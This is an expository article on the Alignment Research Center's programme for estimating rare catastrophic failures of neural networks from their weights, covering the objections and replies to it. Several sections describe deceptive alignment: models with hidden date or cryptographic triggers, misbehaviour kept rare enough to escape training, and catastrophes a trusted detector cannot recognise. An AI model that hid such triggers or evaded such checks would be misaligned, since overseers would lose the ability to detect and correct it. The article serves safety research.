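ARC's reason for optimism is a conjecture that it calls the matching sampling principle. The principle says that for every type of network there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation about as long as the weights or shorter, such that with a budget of N runs:

1. The estimator takes about as long as running the network N times.
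2. Its squared error is at most the variance of the output divided by N, which is the average squared error of naive sampling.
3. It is mechanistic.

As stated, this requirement has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore adds a second input, the context, which is chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. The estimator has to be accurate on average over all contexts, and there are too many contexts for the explanation to list an answer for each. Another version requires that someone can find the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

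The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC's rule of thumb is that a mechanistic estimate should never rely on the assumption that a network's unexamined behaviour resembles its examined behaviour. Suppose a network takes n bits as input, a simple argument gives an average output of 0, and 100 test inputs all give an output of 1. Naive sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator may also run the 100 inputs, but its estimate would be 100/2ⁿ unless the explanation gave a reason to expect an output of 1 on other inputs.

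To show why such an estimator might still do as well as sampling, ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits. By a simple argument, it should output 1 on 50% of inputs, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. A difference too large to be chance must have a cause that an explanation could describe. For example, two parts of the circuit might use the same input bit. The expression (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃) is true one time in eight, but treating its two halves as independent gives one in sixteen.

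Alternatively, the output might depend on only the first ten bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There would be no deeper reason for the 49%. But given the explanation that only those ten bits matter, the estimator could check all 1,024 combinations, which takes about a tenth as many runs as sampling.

The principle remains unproved. ARC has found mechanistic estimators that compete with sampling for several other random problems, such as estimating the chance that a random logical formula is true. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can match any estimation procedure, given access to the process that produced the weights. They acknowledge that the conjecture is bold. It would mean, for instance, that there is a way to estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

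### Guessing zero

Matching the accuracy of sampling is a weak requirement for rare events, because an estimator could meet it while ignoring the event completely. If an event has probability p, naive sampling with N runs has a mean squared error of about p/N, while always answering zero has a squared error of p². Answering zero is therefore at least as accurate whenever p is below 1/N. For a probability of 10⁻⁹ and a budget of a million runs, sampling has a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁵, while answering zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸.

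Giving the event a larger penalty, such as counting a catastrophe as a loss of a billion, does not help because both squared errors grow by the same factor. Averaging over contexts can hide the problem further, because an estimator may be badly wrong about a few dangerous contexts and still have a low average error.

The principle applies to every budget, and an estimate of zero is no longer good enough once N exceeds 1/p. But the estimator may then take as long as the brute-force sampling it was meant to replace. ARC expects that a method able to match sampling on all networks would do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit. This is a hope and does not follow from the principle.

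The broader conjecture sets a higher standard because it also covers importance sampling. In the earlier example of a normal variable exceeding 5, importance sampling had a relative variance of 5.68 per draw, so its mean squared error after N draws is 5.68p²/N. An estimator that always returns zero has a mean squared error of p², which is higher than that of importance sampling from the sixth draw onwards. The higher standard therefore rules out the zero estimator, but only where someone can build a good importance sampler. If nobody can find the failing inputs, the zero estimator may still match every available method.

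Researchers can measure relative error and include zero among the baselines, as Wu and colleagues did. Their result for probabilities 100 times below 1/N clearly passes this test. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which proposes very small trained networks as test cases, still compares estimates with sampling by mean squared error for a given amount of computation. Researchers estimating rare events in those networks would need to take the same precaution.

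### Training on the estimate

ARC ultimately wants to train models to reduce mechanistic estimates of their probability of failure. Like the earlier proposal to train against QLD's estimates, this could make a failure rarer even if it never occurs in the training examples. Cumulant propagation suits this kind of training because its estimates vary smoothly with the weights.

Wu and colleagues tried this on a small problem. They trained a "student" network of width 8 to copy a random "teacher" network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. They treated the two as parts of one larger network that receives the same input twice, so that cumulant propagation could calculate how their outputs vary together. If A is an output of the teacher and B is the corresponding output of the student, the average squared difference is

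(mean of A − mean of B)² + variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B.

The student learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training that used a similar amount of computation. One possible reason is that the accuracy guarantees apply only to random networks, and the student becomes less random as it learns. Another is that sampling errors differ from step to step and tend to cancel, whereas cumulant propagation's errors can push the weights in the same direction at every step.

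This experiment did not involve a rare event, but it illustrates why ARC is interested in mechanistic estimates. Ordinary training used 256 steps with 36 inputs each, or 9,216 in total, so an event with a probability of one in a million would have had less than a 1% chance of appearing even once. A mechanistic estimate could account for the event at every step, provided that it captured the event. If it did not, training might favour weights for which the estimate is too low, and the estimated risk would fall without the model becoming safer. ARC's plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate even when the model is trained to lower its estimates.

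The plan also needs a suitable input distribution. *Where did D go?* points out that ARC's motivation involves a distribution that a developer optimises to provoke catastrophes, while its formal principle assumes uniformly random inputs. ARC had partly anticipated this. A generative model can turn random numbers into realistic inputs and serve as the first part of the network. But the generative model would also be a trained network, so the estimator would need to handle it too.

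Developers can learn the distribution of real users' messages only from examples. ARC accepts learning the input distribution from samples because, it argues, training may have shaped a model to look safe, but nothing has shaped the world's data to deceive us. This addresses the worry about deception, but the examples may still leave out a rare and dangerous kind of message. A distribution fitted to them may then give that kind of message far too little probability, in which case even a perfect analysis of the weights would underestimate the risk.

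## Failures hidden behind a trigger

Analysing a network's weights would be most valuable for a model that behaves well on every input its developers can produce and badly on one that they can't. Hilton gives the example of a model that checks each input for clues about the current year. The model does exactly what its developers want until the clues point to 2032, when it does something completely different. All its testing took place before 2032, so nobody has seen the second behaviour.

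Hilton's example illustrates deceptive alignment, in which a model has harmful goals but behaves well during training so that it can pursue them later. Such a model can get through adversarial training if it can tell a test from real use. It may not even need to do so, because, as the Alignment Research Center points out, a model could misbehave at random, at a rate too low to show up in training but high enough to eventually cause a failure among the many more queries it receives after release.

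### Why a search returns zero

To make Hilton's model fail, a tester needs an input from which the model will infer that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on today's newspaper articles probably won't work, because a capable model could detect other details that don't fit.

Without a convincing input, most of the estimators in earlier sections return zero or close to it. Importance sampling has no failures to reweight. Multilevel splitting may have no rising score to follow, because the model may answer a question set in 2031 just as well as one set in 2026. Extrapolating from the riskiest test queries has the same problem, because their scores may show no trend towards 2032. A score based on the model's internal representation of the date might rise gradually, but a tester would have to suspect a date trigger to choose it.

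### A probability without an example

The probability of a triggering input may be easy to estimate even if nobody can find one. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any text into a 256-bit string called a hash. Computing a hash takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a given hash.

Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, and the target behaviour is outputting one particular hash. SHA-256 outputs look random, so each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes should be about equally likely. This gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸. Importance sampling would return zero because it would never find an input that produces that hash.

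We can check this reasoning with a more common event. The probability that a hash starts with 40 zeros should be 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³. A million attempts would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding such a hash, but a few trillion would be enough to test the estimate.

The calculation assumes that SHA-256 has no hidden pattern that favours the target. This is reasonable because SHA-256 was designed to have no such patterns. The same assumption is much less safe for a trained model, because training may have created a pattern that leads to the failure.

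### Inputs broad enough to include the trigger

In 2024, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center proposed a way to apply this kind of reasoning to neural networks. Testers would choose an input distribution D broad enough to include the trigger with a tiny probability. An estimator would then calculate the probability of failure on D from the network's structure.

This is why Hilton suggests randomising the details of a fake newspaper. Suppose a newspaper from 2032 is convincing only if five details are right, and the testers choose each detail at random from 1,000 options, one of which is right. Only one newspaper in 10¹⁵ would then be convincing, which is far too few to find by sampling. But an estimator that works from the weights might detect that the model checks five details and behaves differently when they are all right.

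Xu suggests two ways to broaden D. Testers could add noise to ordinary inputs. Enough noise would give every possible input some probability, so D would be certain to include the trigger, but most inputs would be nonsense. They could instead have other AI systems modify real inputs or write new ones, which would keep the inputs more realistic.

Hilton adds that testers might be able to define D without being able to sample from it. For example, D could be all inputs whose hash starts with a long string of zeros. Nobody could produce such an input, but an estimator that uses the model's structure might still calculate how the model would respond.

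Xu illustrates the calculation with the earlier example of 20 features, each active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, they are all active together with probability (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. In this example, a catastrophe detector, which decides whether an action is catastrophic, represents each action as a vector. It flags an action only if the vector is too large in 20 particular directions at once, and each feature makes the vector large in one of them.

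Independence is especially doubtful if the failure is deliberate. Suppose the model activates all 20 features whenever it infers that the year is 2032, which happens on one input in 10¹⁵. The true probability is then at least 10⁻¹⁵, which is 10²⁵ times the estimate. To correct this error, the analyst would have to discover from the weights that the features have a common cause.

But Xu argues that even very rough estimates could be useful. Catastrophic actions are complex, so a benign model is extremely unlikely to take one by accident. A deceptive model would take one whenever it mistook a test for a real opportunity, so its probability of catastrophe should be much higher. If the probabilities were 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the benign model and 10⁻²⁰ for the deceptive one, estimates could be off by a factor of 10³⁰ in either direction and still distinguish the two models.

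### Following the distribution through the layers

Xu proposes treating the model and the catastrophe detector as one large network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and applying the estimator to that network.

1. Choose a simple family of distributions for describing the activations at each layer.
2. Start with the input distribution D.
3. Calculate how the next layer changes the distribution, and replace the result with the closest member of the family.
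4. Repeat until the last layer, and read off the probability of a 1.

The simplest family is the multivariate normal distribution, which needs only means, variances and covariances. Using it amounts to cumulant propagation that stops at the second order. Testers could search for the input mean and covariance that give the highest estimated probability of catastrophe, then train the model to lower that estimate. They would be looking for a region that might contain a bad input, rather than for the input itself.

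Xu considers this layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed, because it doesn't keep track of how the network computed each value. Let h be a complicated function that outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. The first layer of a network computes y = h(x) and passes on x and y. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the result equals y. The two results are always equal, so the network always outputs 1.

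The estimator gives a probability of 0.5. The connection between x and y is too complicated for its description of the first layer to capture, so it treats y as a coin flip unrelated to x. At the second layer, it treats the new value of h(x) as another coin flip, and two coin flips agree half the time. If the network made 30 such comparisons, each with a different function, and output 1 only when all of them matched, the estimate would be 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, even though the network would always output 1.

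One remedy is to describe all the layers together, so that the estimator can account for two layers doing the same calculation. But many combinations of activations are impossible because no input produces them, and the description may still give some of them a positive probability. Suppose it does, for a network that checks its own activations for consistency and causes a catastrophe only after a failed check. The real network passes every check, but the estimator predicts that it will sometimes fail, and so reports a risk that does not exist.

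Excluding the impossible combinations doesn't solve the problem either. The description would then correspond to an actual distribution of inputs, and the estimate would be the exact failure rate on those inputs. That rate could be above zero only if at least one of the inputs caused a failure.

Xu shows why this is too restrictive with the example of a function that has N possible inputs. There is a 50% chance that it outputs 0 on all of them and a 50% chance that it outputs 1 on exactly one, and nobody can tell which without a lot of computation. A reasonable estimate of how often it outputs 1 is 1/(2N). But a positive estimate from the restricted method would prove that the function outputs 1 somewhere, and that is too hard to prove. The method would therefore usually have to return zero, as a search would.

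Xu suggests getting around this by tracking summary quantities without requiring that any real distribution match them all. Cumulant propagation does this when it stops at the third order. No real distribution has a nonzero third cumulant and zeros for every higher one, but the method can still give useful estimates for wide random networks.

### The complexity barrier

Xu also acknowledges that an estimator that was accurate for every network would have to solve problems that most computer scientists believe are intractable. His example is a logical formula with three clauses:

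(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

Each of the five variables can be true or false, which gives 32 possible assignments. An assignment satisfies the formula if it makes all three clauses true. Each clause is false for four assignments. Any two clauses contain the same variable with opposite signs, so no assignment makes both false. Twelve assignments therefore fail and 20 succeed, so the probability that a random assignment satisfies the formula is 20/32, or 0.625.

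A simpler estimate treats the clauses as independent. Each is true with probability 7/8, so the estimate is (7/8)³, or 0.670. This is slightly too high because independence implies that the failures sometimes overlap.

Longer formulas can produce much larger errors. Suppose 20 clauses all contain x₁ unnegated and share no other variables. Setting x₁ to true satisfies every clause, so a random assignment satisfies them all with probability at least 50%, but treating the clauses as independent gives (7/8)²⁰, or about 7%. Xu describes methods that correct for patterns like this, such as making a separate estimate for each possible number of true variables. These methods improve the estimate for some formulas, but none is accurate for all.

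An estimator that always came within a factor of ten of the true probability would return zero if no assignment satisfied the formula and a positive number otherwise. It would therefore solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether such a formula has a satisfying assignment. 3-SAT is NP-hard, so a fast (polynomial-time) method for it would give fast methods for a huge class of other problems. A neural network can evaluate these formulas, so a model could be triggered by any assignment that satisfies one.

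The barrier applies to relative accuracy, the kind that matters for rare events. Sampling 10,000 random assignments usually gives the probability for any formula to within about one percentage point, but this cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻²⁰ from zero.

Whether a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

### What the training process "knows"

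Xu responds to the barrier by arguing that an estimator only has to handle the formulas that training might produce. For example, a model might have a trigger formula with 200 variables and 2,000 clauses. If someone chose the clauses at random, the estimate that assumes independence would be (7/8)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹¹⁶. This is exactly right on average over random formulas, because any given assignment has a 7/8 chance of satisfying each random clause. It is wrong for nearly every individual formula, since most have no satisfying assignment, but it is a reasonable estimate for someone who knows only that the formula is random.

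Suppose someone chose an assignment first and then wrote 2,000 clauses that it satisfies. The probability is at least 2⁻²⁰⁰, or 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, about 10⁵⁵ times higher. Working out the assignment from the finished formula might be hard, but anyone who watched the author write the formula could have noted the assignment down.

Xu hopes that something similar is possible for neural networks. The estimator would start by treating the network as random, then update its estimate as training changed the weights. If training created a trigger, the information needed to detect it would have been available during training. This idea motivates the version of the matching sampling principle that requires someone to find an explanation during training.

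Hilton makes a similar argument about backdoors, which are triggers hidden in a model. There may be no efficient way to tell from the weights whether a backdoor exists, but if an explanation points it out, its probability may be easy to estimate. This approach would be less useful to someone who downloads a finished model and has no record of its training.

ARC's experiment on language models did not test this hope, because the target behaviours were randomly chosen tokens and not hidden triggers.

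### Deciding what counts as a catastrophe

An estimator can only give the probability that the detector flags an action, so the result also depends on the detector. Xu defines a catastrophe as something that must never happen. Destroying all life on Earth would count, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, though clearly undesirable, would not. The detector needs a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, and it must also be possible to build a useful model that almost never sets it off.

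Xu's default plan is to use a weaker but trusted AI system as the detector. To compensate for its weakness, the detector would get more time to think. It would also question the stronger model about its plan, run experiments, and flag anything it did not understand. In ARC's 2025 version of the plan, several copies of GPT-5 would work together to investigate each action.

Checking every action with such a detector after release might be too expensive, and blocking an action could be catastrophic in an emergency with no safe alternative. Xu therefore wants to use the detector during training to make the model itself safe.

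The detector could miss most catastrophes and still be useful. If it recognised one in a million of them, the estimate for a deceptive model would be a million times too low, but it could still be far higher than the estimate for a benign model. The plan fails if there are catastrophes that the detector can never recognise. A deceptive model that could identify these could cause only them, and its estimated risk would be no higher than a benign model's.

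The detector might also raise false alarms on some harmless actions, much as small changes to an image can confuse a classifier. If a benign model produced such actions with probability 10⁻¹², and the detector caught a deceptive model's mistakes with probability 10⁻¹⁵, the false alarms would hide the difference between the models.

ARC hopes to improve the detector with mechanistic anomaly detection, which would examine whether an action looks safe because it is safe or because the model selected it to look safe to the detector. Xu gave this problem lower priority because he thought ARC was more likely to fail at estimating the probability than at defining the catastrophe.

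### Objections from a former ARC researcher

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025. After leaving, he published a series of LessWrong posts about obstacles to ARC's programme, and ARC announced the series on its blog. In the post *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi (2025) describes good estimation as extremely hard and potentially impossible.

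Matolcsi asks how likely ChatGPT would be, if given ten random words from a dictionary, to write at least 100 words and end with a particular death threat. Many different stories could lead to that ending, and he doesn't see how anyone could estimate their combined probability. If ChatGPT can search the web while it writes, the probability also depends on what it finds.

Some of the information needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure may not be in the model's weights. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two prompts out of 10,000. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability 8 × 10⁻¹². But if 1% of the extremely untrue prompts also have the other two properties, the probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 250,000 times higher. How often the properties occur together depends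 on the people who write prompts, and the model may never have learned it.

ARC usually answers that the estimator needs only the information the model has. A model that is deliberately waiting for an opportunity must have some expectation that the opportunity will come. Matolcsi considers this reasonable but says it would help little with accidental misbehaviour, because a model usually has no information about how often an unexpected prompt will trigger it.

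He also says that after a year at ARC he still could not explain what "knowing" meant in this argument. It might mean the model's own estimate of how likely its trigger is to appear. But a deceptive model would not reveal that estimate when asked, so extracting it would be a case of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of recovering information a model holds when its answers may be dishonest. ARC was already working on that problem, and Matolcsi does not see how following distributions through a network would help with it.

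Another objection concerns triggers that are almost impossible to include in D, the input distribution. Matolcsi borrows an example from Paul Christiano, whose ideas shaped ARC's programme. A model behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Multiplying the factors to check them is easy, but no computer could find them when Matolcsi wrote. A randomly guessed prime of the right length would have a chance of about 10⁻³⁰⁵ of being one of the factors. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of misbehaviour would then be so small that training against it would probably not change the model's behaviour.

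A tester who suspected this trigger could define D as the set of inputs that contain the correct factors, as in Hilton's example with hashes. But the model could have used any of countless other puzzles. Xu acknowledges this difficulty and adds that the trigger might instead be a future event that the model has predicted and the testers have not.

### ARC's replies

Members of ARC replied to Matolcsi in the comments on another post in the series, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). One of them considered the danger that small estimates would be "lost in the noise" to be among Matolcsi's most serious objections. After further discussion, the same person agreed that any realistic application would have to deal with facts that a model learns from real-world data. No calculation can derive these facts from the weights alone.

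A 2026 reply, evidently from Christiano, sets a more ambitious goal. ARC had once expected to leave some facts about a network's calculations unexplained, such as a chess program's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. This raised the worry that an estimator might accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way, without an explanation. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation and to learn only facts about outside data. For example, ARC's estimator should predict how much losing the queen reduces a chess program's chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than playing out a number of games would.

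The reply proposes that the estimator prefer simple facts about outside data. "The word 'Obama' often follows 'Barack'" is a simple fact, so the estimator can accept it without an explanation. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the estimator should look for simpler facts that explain the good behaviour. One such fact might be that the model behaves well only when it detects a test. According to the reply, ARC has given this part of the plan less attention but could test it soon after learning to explain networks in purely computational settings.

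Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he presents its work as a backup in case existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He puts the chance of this at 20–30%. ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which for a neural network means training it. He gives the second assumption less than even odds.

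Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.
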